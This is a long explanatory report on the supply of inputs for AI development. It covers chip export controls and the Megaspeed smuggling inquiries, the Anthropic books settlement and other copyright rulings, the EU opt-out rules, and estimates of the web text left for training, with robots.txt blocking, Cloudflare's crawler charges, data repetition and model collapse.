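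The shortage has therefore probably slowed the spread of Chinese AI services more than it has lowered the quality of the best models. The effect on quality may come later, because operators of rented chips have until February to get licences, and models released in late 2026 used computing from before the November rule. Parekh expects the American lead, now between three and six months, to grow to nine.

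### Smuggling and the Megaspeed inquiries

CSIS left smuggled chips out of its totals because nobody has a reliable count of them. Nvidia long denied that its best chips were being diverted to China, but on 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). His statement shows that Nvidia now accepts that smuggling happens, but it doesn't establish how much there is or who is responsible.

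Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought Nvidia chips. Commerce Department investigators began examining it in 2024 because they suspected it of diverting chips to China. They asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June. Huang told senators that Megaspeed had not wanted Nvidia to look into some of the chips at its data centres. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

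Nvidia says that the government never formally warned it about Megaspeed. BIS can use an "is informed" letter to tell a company that it needs a licence to ship to a particular customer. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the committee's chairman has asked the Commerce Secretary for a list of every such letter since January 2025. If BIS suspected Megaspeed for a year and sent no letter, that would strengthen Nvidia's defence and make the government's enforcement look weaker.

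More serious allegations come from unnamed officials. The New York Times reported that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Commerce investigators in August 2025, citing Kessler's permission, and that the case later moved to the Justice Department. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays the claim that the inquiry stalled. The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book". The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say Kessler pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

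The Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) reports that no charges or court filings were public as of 1 December. Huang resigned on 12 November amid allegations about a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and Nvidia has since reinstated him. House Democrats are separately investigating whether Nvidia influenced the Commerce Department's inquiry.

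Whatever investigators find, the case shows how much enforcement depends on sellers knowing where chips go after a sale. CNAS recommends location verification to reduce that dependence. In one version, a trusted server sends the chip a coded request and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond proves that the chip is within 150 kilometres of the server. This could reveal that a chip has moved from Singapore to China, but not who is using a chip that has stayed in Singapore.

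### Whether to sell China more chips

CNAS argues that every chip exported to China, even an older model, leaves one fewer for American companies and their allies. In March 2026, when uncertainty over the rules held up H200 sales, Nvidia moved TSMC capacity from the H200 to its new Rubin accelerators, for which OpenAI, Google and others had placed firm orders.

That example supports CNAS's general point, but the trade-off isn't one for one. The H200 uses a process from TSMC's 5-nanometre family and Rubin uses a 3-nanometre one, so TSMC can't make Rubin dies on wafers meant for H200s. Memory makers can switch more easily, because all HBM starts as DRAM wafers. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of HBM and a Rubin has 288, so on capacity alone two H200s use about as much memory as one Rubin. If 600,000 H200s really are waiting in Hong Kong, neither country is using their HBM, which would be enough for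 about 290,000 Rubins.

Opponents of the controls argue that the restrictions strengthen Chinese suppliers. A company that can't rely on Nvidia has to buy from Huawei and adapt its software to Huawei's chips, and its purchases help fund the next generation of those chips. McGuire says the Trump administration approved the H200 partly because of concern about Huawei's rise, but thinks that concern is misplaced. James argues that the approval came too late because Chinese chips had already taken over the market.

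Events in 2026 weaken the case that selling more Nvidia chips would hold Huawei back. McGuire had thought China was refusing the H20 mainly to negotiate for better chips. Washington then offered a much better chip, and Beijing still held back most of the imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology. Huawei would therefore have had a protected market even without American chip controls.

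In the short term, Huawei's output also depends less on demand than on SMIC's production and the supply of HBM, both of which American controls restrict. While those limits hold, Huawei can't make many more accelerators even if Chinese orders rise. If SMIC and CXMT overcome them, the customers and software that Huawei gained during the shortage will be worth much more, and the opponents' argument will be stronger than it was in 2026.

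## The Anthropic books settlement and the law on training data

AI developers need text as well as chips and memory. Anyone can copy text at almost no cost, so its supply depends on how much exists, who allows access to it, and what copyright law permits. Copyright owners have the exclusive right to copy their books and articles, and training a model involves copying everything in the training set many times. American developers rely on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission, but in late 2026 courts still disagreed about how far it covers training. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over obtaining pirated books, the largest known copyright payout in American history.

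### How Anthropic got its books

Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in his *Order on Fair Use* (2025). In early 2021 Ben Mann, an Anthropic co-founder, downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. That June he downloaded at least five million more copies from the pirate site Library Genesis (LibGen), and in July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). Anthropic could have bought books, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog".

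Anthropic later became less keen on training with pirated books, for legal reasons. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to get "all the books in the world". Turvey emailed major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse. The company then spent many millions of dollars on millions of printed books, often second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

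Anthropic put all these files, including pirated books it had decided not to train on, into a central library that it meant to keep forever. Engineers picked sets of books from the library for each model. They made a working copy of each book, removed page numbers and other clutter, converted the text into tokens, and copied the tokens repeatedly during training. Alsup assumed, as the authors claimed, that the finished models had memorised much of the text. But software filtered the models' answers before they reached users, and the authors did not claim that Claude had ever given a user an infringing copy.

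### The four fair-use factors

Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in August 2024. American law lists four factors for judging fair use, and in June 2025 Judge Alsup applied them separately to the training copies, the scanned books and the pirated library.

| Factor | Training copies | Bought and scanned books | Pirated library |
|---|---|---|---|
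| Purpose and character of the use | favours fair use | favours fair use | against |
| Nature of the work | against | against | against |
| Amount used | favours fair use | favours fair use | against |
| Effect on the work's market | favours fair use | neutral | against |
| Result | fair | fair | not fair |

The first factor depends largely on whether a use is transformative, meaning that it does something new with the work rather than just replacing it. Alsup called training "quintessentially transformative" and compared it to a person reading the classics, absorbing them and then writing something different. He found scanning fair for a narrower reason, which was that Anthropic had paid for each printed book and replaced it with one digital copy. The pirated files replaced books that Anthropic could have bought, and its plan to train on some of the files did not excuse taking them all.

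The second factor went against Anthropic throughout, because the books were expressive works and Anthropic had chosen them for their good writing.

On the third factor, Anthropic had copied whole books, but Alsup asked whether training reasonably required that much. The authors' better argument was that Anthropic did not need their books at all. Alsup accepted that it could have trained its models on other books or none by spending more on staff writers, engineers and electricity, but the law requires a copy to be only reasonably necessary, not strictly necessary. The finding also matters outside the courtroom because it means Anthropic could have replaced books with other inputs if it had spent more.

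On the fourth factor, the authors argued that Claude would produce a flood of competing works and that free copying would destroy a new market in training licences. Alsup assumed both were true but held that neither counted against fair use. He reasoned that teaching schoolchildren to write well also creates competition for authors, and that copyright does not protect authors from it. He treated the pirated copies differently because each one replaced a sale.

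Anthropic had therefore won on training, but it still faced a trial over the pirated library.

### Why Anthropic settled

In July 2025 Alsup certified a class action, which allowed the three authors to sue on behalf of everyone with the same claim over books from LibGen and PiLiMi. The class covered only books with a standard catalogue number and a registration made in time with the US Copyright Office. Without registration, an owner generally cannot claim statutory damages. These conditions and the removal of duplicates reduced millions of files to 482,460 works.

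A copyright owner can claim statutory damages without proving any loss. A jury sets the amount for each work. The legal minimum is normally $750 per work, and the maximum is $30,000, or $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.

| Payment per work | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|
| $750, the usual minimum | $362 million |
| $3,109, the settlement before costs | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000, the maximum without wilfulness | $14.5 billion |
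| $150,000, the maximum for wilful infringement | $72.4 billion |

A jury award of more than $3,109 a work, about 2% of the maximum, would have left Anthropic worse off than settling. Its staff had known that the files were pirated, so there was a serious risk that the jury would find the infringement wilful. The maximum total award could have been up to about 70 times the company's annual revenue from Claude, which Alsup put at over $1 billion.

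Anthropic's victory on training did not reduce this risk, because the damages depended on the number of pirated works, not on what the company did with them. Anthropic could not count on an appeal either, because a defendant that appeals a large award usually has to provide security for the money in the meantime. A developer can therefore win the main legal argument and still find a trial too risky.

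The authors also had reasons to settle. Anthropic had already asked an appeals court to undo the class certification. The district court's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) adds that judges might have found a multibillion-dollar award unconstitutionally large.

Anthropic and the authors signed an outline agreement in August 2025, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026. By then owners had claimed 440,490 of the works, or 91.3%. The unclaimed money goes to the other claimants, not back to Anthropic. The judge also cut the lawyers' fees from the $187.5 million they had requested to about $101.6 million. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) calculates that $3,127 is left for each claimed work. Where a publishing contract is still in force, the author and publisher normally split that equally.

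Several appeals followed, mostly from law firms that wanted a share of the fees. About 70% of each award would go out in the week of 23 November, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website. Class counsel had put the first payments at $2,203.56 a work, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Bartz Class Counsels says payouts on or before Nov. 15* (2026). Anthropic had until September 2027 to finish paying. But its $81.3 billion stock-market listing made the last $450 million due within 30 days, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026).

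Anthropic's settlement payment did not buy it any training data. The company has to destroy the pirated files, and the authors gave up only their claims about past copying of the listed works. They can still sue over Claude's outputs or future training. Anthropic also stated that none of its commercially released models was trained on the LibGen or PiLiMi files.

Owners of 1,802 works opted out of the settlement. At $150,000 per work, their claims could reach $270 million. Some of these owners have agreed with Anthropic to try private mediation by 14 June 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Joint filing* (2026).

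### Other American rulings

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, a similar case about Meta's Llama models. Chhabria agreed that training was transformative but disagreed with Alsup about harm to the market for books. He reasoned that a model trained on books can produce competing works so quickly and cheaply that demand for the originals falls, even if it never copies a sentence. He thought this "market dilution" would often make unlicensed training illegal, and rejected the comparison with schoolchildren because no pupil can produce books on that scale.

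Meta won anyway, because the authors had offered no useful evidence of dilution. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, summarises the result as meaning that training is usually not fair use but was excused here by "poor lawyering". By July 2026 nobody had appealed the fair-use ruling, and a trial was still to come on other issues, including whether Meta shared pirated books with other people while downloading them.

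Alsup and Chhabria disagree mainly about which losses copyright should prevent, and less about what AI does. Better sales data could show how much income authors lose to AI-written books. This evidence would matter a great deal under Chhabria's approach but very little under Alsup's.

One AI developer, Ross Intelligence, lost its case. It had trained a legal research tool on headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in court decisions, written by editors at Westlaw, a rival service owned by Thomson Reuters. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), an opinion of 29 September, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit upheld the ruling against Ross. It held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross had used them for a very similar purpose, to compete directly with their owner.

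Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's handling of merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be put in only a few ways. A headnote that restates a judge's legal point is an obvious candidate for that rule. But the ruling is less threatening to chatbot developers than it looks, because Ross's tool found existing court opinions rather than writing new text. Alsup had distinguished the lower court's decision on that ground. The Third Circuit's decisions also do not bind courts in California or New York, where many of the big AI cases are.

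The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft in New York. The judge refused in 2025 to dismiss their main claims, and by early November 2026 both sides were waiting for a decision on fair use. The publishers are claiming for 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). At the minimum of $750 per work, damages would be $8.1 billion, more than five times what Anthropic paid. At the maximum for wilful infringement, they would be $1.6 trillion. A court is unlikely to award the maximum, and the number of works could fall because the law counts all the parts of a compilation as one work.

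The US government has sided with OpenAI, telling the judge that training on copyrighted text should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. Several other briefs attack the market-dilution theory directly, Rijo reports. Even if the judge accepts that theory, the publishers will be in no better position than the authors in *Kadrey* unless they have produced the evidence those authors lacked.

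### Munich and London

Courts in Germany and Britain have focused on whether a trained model contains copies of the works it learned from. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple requests. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA. It held that the model had memorised the lyrics, that storing them in its parameters counted as copying, and that OpenAI, not the user, was responsible for the output. OpenAI could still appeal.

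A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator. During the trial, the photo agency Getty Images had dropped its claim about training because it could not show that any had happened in Britain. It argued instead that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The judge rejected this because the model did not store Getty's pictures, although Getty won a narrow point about its trade marks. Getty later got permission to appeal.

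The difference comes partly from the evidence. GEMA could show lyrics coming out of the model nearly word for word, while Getty accepted that Stable Diffusion held no copies of its photographs. Alsup assumed that Claude's models contained copies but still ruled for Anthropic because the public never saw them. A developer can reduce its risk under all three rulings by removing duplicates from its training data and filtering answers, which are both much cheaper than training without the text. But in Germany a filter would not remedy the copying that the Munich court found inside the model.

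### The European opt-out

The European Union's 2019 copyright directive has specific rules for text and data mining, which means using software to analyse large amounts of material for patterns. Article 4 lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for this purpose unless the owner has reserved the right. For material on the internet, the reservation should be machine-readable, so that a program collecting text can recognise it. Article 3 gives universities and other research organisations a similar permission for scientific research, and owners cannot opt out of it.

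A European publisher that opts out can offer its text for sale to developers. American publishers lack this bargaining position under Alsup's approach because they cannot charge for a use that the law already allows. But European owners have to opt out themselves, and many authors do not control the websites that carry their writing. The rule also may not cover everything a developer does. The Munich court held that it permits copies made for analysis but not the memorised lyrics in a finished model.

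The EU's AI Act adds two duties for companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe. They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including by using up-to-date technology to detect opt-outs. They must also publish a summary of their training content. The official template covers the main datasets and the top 10% of websites by amount of text collected, with a lighter requirement for small companies. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaches since August 2026.

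The Act's preamble says that developers should respect EU opt-outs wherever they train their models. This is ambitious because copyright normally applies country by country, which is why Getty had to abandon its training claim. The Commission can use access to the European market as leverage, but a publisher that wants damages for copying in Texas will probably have to sue in the United States.

### What licences cost

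Some developers have bought licences, although few have published their prices. The figures below come from press reports and company statements.

| Owner and developer | Year | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| HarperCollins and Microsoft | 2024 | $5,000 a book for three years, split equally between author and publisher |
| News Corp and OpenAI | 2024 | over $250 million in five years, partly as credit for OpenAI's products |
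| Reddit and Google | 2024 | about $60 million a year |
| Informa and Microsoft | 2024 | $10 million at first, then regular payments until 2027 |
| New York Times and Amazon | 2025 | $20 million to $25 million a year |

These are imperfect guides to the price of training data because several of the deals also cover showing users recent articles or posts. A newspaper can keep charging for news, whereas a developer may need an old novel only once.

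Some rights holders have invested in AI companies or planned products with them. Disney agreed in December 2025 to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and let its video generator use Disney characters, according to PYMNTS. Warner Music settled its lawsuits against the music generators Suno and Udio and planned joint products with them. Owners of famous characters and songs can negotiate such deals because users ask for their work by name, which few people do with a backlist novel or a local news report.

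### The case for paying and the case against

Rights holders argue that developers are building valuable products from their work and should pay for it as they pay for chips. Alsup found that Anthropic valued the authors' books for the quality of their writing, which supports part of this argument. Existing licences also suggest that a market is possible. News organisations told the New York court that OpenAI and Microsoft want to be able to copy entire articles freely, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*.

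Developers reply that a model learns general patterns of language from a book and doesn't sell the book. OpenAI argues in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that fair use makes possible the help people get from its models, including in medicine and science. Anthropic told Alsup that negotiating licences would cost more than the licences were worth, so developers would either stop dealing with copyright owners or stop developing the technology.

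That last argument is much stronger for web pages than for books. Nobody could negotiate one by one with the owners of billions of web pages, but a single agreement with the publisher Bloomsbury could have covered 14,087 books, or 3% of those in the Anthropic settlement, if its authors had consented.

The argument about lost licence fees is partly circular. Owners lose a fee only if the law entitles them to charge one, which is what the courts are trying to decide. The market dilution argument avoids this problem because it concerns sales of the books themselves. That may be why so many of OpenAI's supporters have attacked it.

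### A small cost or a barrier

Copyright has so far cost little compared with computing. The $1.5 billion settlement equals about 0.2% of the almost $700 billion that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned to invest in 2026, or roughly 19 hours of their spending. It would have bought about 50,000 H100s at Epoch AI's price of $30,000 each, three times as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. The settlement was a large expense for one company, but it did not stop Anthropic from building better models.

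Under Alsup's ruling, getting books legally is cheap. If a used book costs $10 and scanning it costs another $10 (both figures are guesses), a million books would cost $20 million. At those prices, the 482,460 works in the settlement would have cost less than $10 million, about 1/150 of what Anthropic ended up paying.

If developers had to buy licences at HarperCollins's price, a million books would cost $5 billion for three years. The biggest technology companies could afford that, but a new developer with a few hundred million dollars could not. The EFF, a digital rights group that supports fair use, warns that the copyright rulings will help decide whether an open market or an oligopoly shapes AI. The concern is reasonable, but free text alone would not make the industry open, because the accelerators for a single leading model already cost hundreds of millions of dollars in 2024.

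Books are also a small part of training data. If a typical book has 100,000 words, or about 130,000 tokens, the works in the settlement contain about 63 billion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 200 times as many. Licensing all 15 trillion at HarperCollins's price per token would cost about $577 billion, nearly as much as the five companies' total planned investment for 2026.

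No developer would pay such a sum, and most web text would sell for far less than a published book, if its owners could be found. Developers would more likely license only the best text, drop much of the rest, and train more on data they already own or can generate. Companies such as Google and Meta, which have their own user data, would lose the least. The New York Times case matters more for the supply of training data than the Anthropic settlement, because it concerns text that developers took from the open web and cannot replace by buying second-hand books.

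## How much web text is left and who may collect it

Language models learn mostly from text on the open web. Much of that text reaches developers through Common Crawl, a non-profit that has copied web pages since 2008 and gives the copies away. Its archive can be used to estimate roughly how much usable text exists. Common Crawl is also central to the dispute over permission, because more and more site owners refuse to let its crawler (a program that visits and copies pages) collect their text.

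### From web pages to a training set

Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes a two-week crawl of 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts. Most of a web page is code, so the compressed files of plain text take 5.84 tebibytes, compared with about 85 for the full pages.

About a third of the addresses, 0.7 billion, were new to the archive. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimates that an average page has 7,000 bytes of plain text and that a token takes up about 4 bytes, which gives 1,750 tokens a page. The new pages would hold about 1.2 trillion tokens. Twelve such crawls a year would add almost 15 trillion tokens, about as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. But some of the text at new addresses is old or copied from elsewhere.

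Developers throw most of this text away. Their filters remove duplicates, spam, badly written pages and personal details such as addresses. Villalobos and colleagues describe an experiment in which ordinary filters cut a sample of Common Crawl to 20% of its original size. The researchers then ranked the remaining text by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Models did best when trained on the half selected by this ranking, or 10% of the original sample. Adding the other half was no better than repeating the selected half.

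Another team filtered less strictly and still produced a web dataset that worked better than hand-picked collections. Villalobos and colleagues judge from such results that developers can use 10% to 40% of web text after removing duplicates. They estimate that Common Crawl's whole archive holds 130 trillion tokens, so 13 to 52 trillion would be usable. Llama's 2024 training set was already within that range.

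### Estimating the stock

Common Crawl covers only part of the web. To estimate the rest, Villalobos and colleagues use the size of Google's index, which they put at 250 billion pages, with a range from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. They then calculate

**tokens = pages × bytes per page ÷ bytes per token**

The central values give about 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that allows for the uncertainty in each number has a median of 510 trillion and a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

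Two adjustments to the estimate of 510 trillion tokens remove low-quality text and count some text several times, because a model can usefully read the same page more than once. With round numbers from within the paper's ranges, 510 trillion × 20% × 3 readings is about 300 trillion. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the revised 2024 version of the paper, also gives 300 trillion, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. In this calculation, only about 100 trillion of the 300 trillion tokens are distinct usable text, and the rest are repeats.

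Epoch AI gives an 80% chance that developers will be using the whole stock at some point between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median. Its original 2022 paper predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. The later date is due more to new research than to growth of the web. Researchers found that well-filtered web pages were as good for training as books and scientific papers, which made the estimated stock five times larger. They also found that training on the same text repeatedly did little harm, which raised the estimate another two to five times.

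The date also depends on how much text developers use for each model parameter. For a given amount of computing, about 20 tokens per parameter gives the best results. Many developers use more text and fewer parameters because a smaller model is cheaper to run once trained. According to Epoch AI, the stock would run out in 2027 if developers used five times that ratio, and would have run out in 2025 if they used a hundred times.

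### The forecast against real training sets

Villalobos and colleagues found that the largest training sets had grown about 2.4-fold a year. If that continued from Llama 3.1's 15 trillion tokens in July 2024, the time left would be

**years = ln(stock ÷ 15 trillion) ÷ ln(2.4)**

| Stock, including repetition | Multiple of Llama's training set | Fully used |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion tokens | 7 | September 2026 |
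| 300 trillion tokens | 20 | December 2027 |
| 1,000 trillion tokens | 67 | May 2029 |

A tenfold error in the stock changes the date by less than three years. The growth rate of training datasets matters more, and it has become harder to observe. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in April 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, 2.4 times Llama's total, but these included text written by earlier Qwen models. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, used only 15.5 trillion for Kimi K2 three months later.

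If training sets had kept growing at the old rate, the largest in mid-2026 would have had about 86 trillion tokens, close to the total for all distinct usable text on the indexed web. Leading American developers do not publish their totals, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has reached that size. Models kept improving in 2026, which could mean that developers still had unused text or had found other things to train on.

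### Robots.txt and the sites that closed

These estimates assume that developers may collect whatever they can reach. Website owners have traditionally stated their wishes about crawling in a file called robots.txt. An owner can ask OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, to stay away from the whole site by adding a line that names it, followed by "Disallow: /".

A robots.txt file is only a request. A crawler's operator decides whether to read it and can give the crawler a false name, since the file "cannot identify who is crawling", according to Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026). Search engines have mostly obeyed these files anyway. Sites wanted visitors from search, but they would have blocked a search engine by stronger means if it had ignored their wishes.

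In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) measured how quickly these requests changed once sites knew about AI training. They took the 2,000 sites that supplied the most tokens to each of C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three public training sets made from Common Crawl. This gave them 3,950 different sites, to which they added a random sample of 10,000 smaller ones. They used the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine to recover each site's robots.txt file and terms of service month by month from January 2016 to April 2024.

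In the year to April 2024, the share of training-set text from sites that fully excluded at least one major AI crawler rose from about 1% to between 5% and 7%. Among the largest sites, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33%, depending on the training set. It rose most among news sites, from 3% to almost 45%. Many more sites restricted crawling in their terms of service, and these restrictions covered 45% of the text in C4, one of the training sets.

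"At least one" is important here, because a site that excluded only OpenAI counted as closed. The figures for single crawlers are lower.

| Crawler | Share of text on C4's largest sites that it was asked not to collect |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25.9% |
| Anthropic | 13.3% |
| Common Crawl | 13.3% |
| Google, for AI | 9.8% |
| Meta | 4.1% |
| Internet Archive | 3.2% |
| Google, for search | 1.0% |

The restrictions also came too late to remove text that developers had already copied, so they mainly affect new writing and new developers. If crawlers obey them, future training sets will have less news and discussion and more text from shops and company websites.

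Zyte's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*, published in September 2026, found that nearly 40% of the world's top sites were closed to AI crawlers that obey robots.txt. Zyte sells web-scraping tools, so it has an interest in the subject. Rijo's *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (2026) reports that only 17% of all sites using Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of the web, block AI training. As in the earlier audit, large sites seem much more likely than small ones to block AI data collection.

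### Cloudflare's blocks and charges

Cloudflare can enforce a site's refusal to be crawled because requests for its customers' pages pass through its network. On 1 July 2025 it began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and let existing customers turn the block on with one click, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Cloudflare To Block AI Crawlers By Default & Pay Per Crawl Model* (2025). It also launched Pay Per Crawl, which let sites charge crawlers for each page.

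Sites could not easily block all AI crawlers because Google, Apple and Microsoft each use one crawler for both search and AI training, and a site that blocked it would disappear from that company's search results. In July 2026 Cloudflare announced that it would also block these crawlers on pages with advertising unless the companies let sites allow one use without the other (Constantin, 2026, *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up*). In September it offered sites a compromise setting that blocks the training crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon but admits the three search companies' crawlers, with a request not to train on what they collect.

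The three search companies therefore still receive the pages, and site owners have to trust them not to train AI on pages collected for search. Rijo adds that Microsoft does not plan to support the new request until early 2027. A developer without a search engine gets nothing from these sites. Measures meant to give publishers more power over AI companies may strengthen the ones that already dominate search.

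A modest price per page would not stop a large developer. If sites charged a tenth of a cent per page and a fifth of the text survived filtering, a training set of 15 trillion tokens would require about 43 billion pages and cost $43 million. That is less than a tenth of the cost, at Epoch AI's price, of the accelerators that trained Llama 3.1 405B. Common Crawl and most university laboratories could not pay that much. The main obstacle for large developers is that many of the best sites would rather negotiate a licence or refuse.

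Cloudflare has since moved towards charging for use. Under Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026), which entered beta testing on 30 September, AI companies report when they have used a publisher's work and Cloudflare handles the payments. Publishers have to rely on the companies' reports. A second system, which charges AI agents for each request, was still in a closed test in October, according to Southern's *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta* (2026).

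### Reddit's lawsuits

Reddit, whose forums are a rich source of ordinary conversation, has sold licences to some developers and sued others. Its case against Anthropic relies on its user agreement. Judge Trina Thompson found that the agreement bound Anthropic, citing an alleged 100,000 visits by its bots, and refused to keep Reddit's five claims in federal court (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*). The decision settles which court will hear the claims, but Reddit still has to prove them.

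If Reddit wins, a website could use its terms of service to restrict training even where copyright law allows it. This would matter most for sites like Reddit, which publish text that their users wrote. It would also give legal force to the terms that, according to Longpre and colleagues, most crawlers ignore.

In its other case, Reddit accuses SerpApi, a scraping company, of taking Reddit posts from Google's search results and selling them to the AI company Perplexity. A judge in Manhattan largely refused to dismiss the case, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal* and MediaPost's *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi* (2026). It is hard to close a site completely because a site that wants to appear in search has to let Google show some of its text, and others can copy it from there.

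### Researchers and archives

Publishers have targeted Common Crawl because AI companies use its archive. In June 2026 Digital Content Next, which represents American online publishers, sent Common Crawl a letter demanding that it stop scraping their sites and remove their work, according to Southern (2026) in *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content*. Tobitt (2026) also covers the dispute in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*.

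Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl had 12% fewer pages and 16% fewer hosts than its July 2025 crawl, which contained 2.42 billion pages from 47.6 million hosts (Vaughan, 2025, *July 2025 Crawl and Web Graphs*). Blocking may be part of the reason, but Common Crawl does not give a cause, and two crawls are too few to show a trend.

Losing the archive would hurt academic researchers more than the large AI companies, which run their own crawlers and have kept their old copies. Tori Noble, writing on Techdirt in June 2026, points out that journalists, security researchers and the Internet Archive also depend on automated access. Longpre and colleagues, for example, could not have done their audit without the Internet Archive's old copies of robots.txt files.

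Site owners also have reasonable complaints. Noble accepts that AI crawlers can slow a site down or knock it offline, and that some sites cannot afford bigger servers. Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026), in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, argue that the old exchange, in which sites supplied text and platforms sent them readers, has broken down. They say owners are most likely to hold back the most valuable material, which is usually written by people. Robots.txt is a poor remedy because it sorts crawlers by name, so a site cannot use it to admit everyone doing research.

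### Reading the same text again

The cheapest substitute for new text is old text. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained about 400 models, some with as many as 9 billion parameters, on different amounts of text and different numbers of repetitions. They found that up to four readings were almost as good as the same amount of new text. After that, the benefit of each extra reading fell quickly. Their results fit the formula

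**value = U × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R/15.4))]**

where U is the amount of different text and R is the number of readings after the first.

| Readings | Equivalent amount of new text |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 × U |
| 16 | 10.6 × U |
| 40 | 15.2 × U |

Training a model on the same text forty times takes ten times as much computing as training on it four times, but is worth only about four times as much. Villalobos and colleagues therefore allow for a gain of at most fivefold from repetition. Their estimate of the stock already includes this gain, so repetition cannot postpone the dates when they expect text to run out.

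### Text written by models

OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. But a model trained on such text may learn the mistakes of the model that produced it.

In a paper that *Nature* published in 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement training set, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. After several generations the output had become repetitive nonsense. They called this model collapse.

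When models train on text written by earlier models, rare material disappears first. If one document in 1,000 mentions some fact and a model writes 1,000 documents at the same rate, there is a 37% chance that none will mention it. If none does, the next model cannot learn the fact and the loss is permanent. The damage was much smaller when the researchers kept 10% of the original text in every generation's training data.

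Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that developers do not delete their old data. They compared replacing the training set in each generation with adding new synthetic text to the existing data. The models got steadily worse when the data were replaced, but not when they accumulated. In a simple mathematical model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate, successive generations contribute 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on times the error of the first generation, so the total never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times that first error.

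Their experiments show that synthetic text need not harm a model, but a developer short of data needs text that improves it. Moonshot tested this for Kimi K2 in 2025 by having a model reword passages. A model trained ten times on the original passages scored 24% on a test of factual questions, while one trained once on each of ten reworded versions scored 29%. Rewording seems to help a model learn what a text contains, though it adds no new facts.

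The reply to Shumailov and colleagues also assumes that developers keep a good supply of human writing. They have plenty of older text, but to cover new events and ideas they need recent pages, which increasingly contain unlabelled AI text or come from sites that refuse crawlers.

### Tasks with checkable answers

Synthetic data works best when a program can filter out the mistakes. A model can attempt a mathematics problem many times, and a program can check each attempt against the correct answer. If the model writes code, the program can run it against tests. Training a model on the scores its own attempts receive is a form of reinforcement learning.

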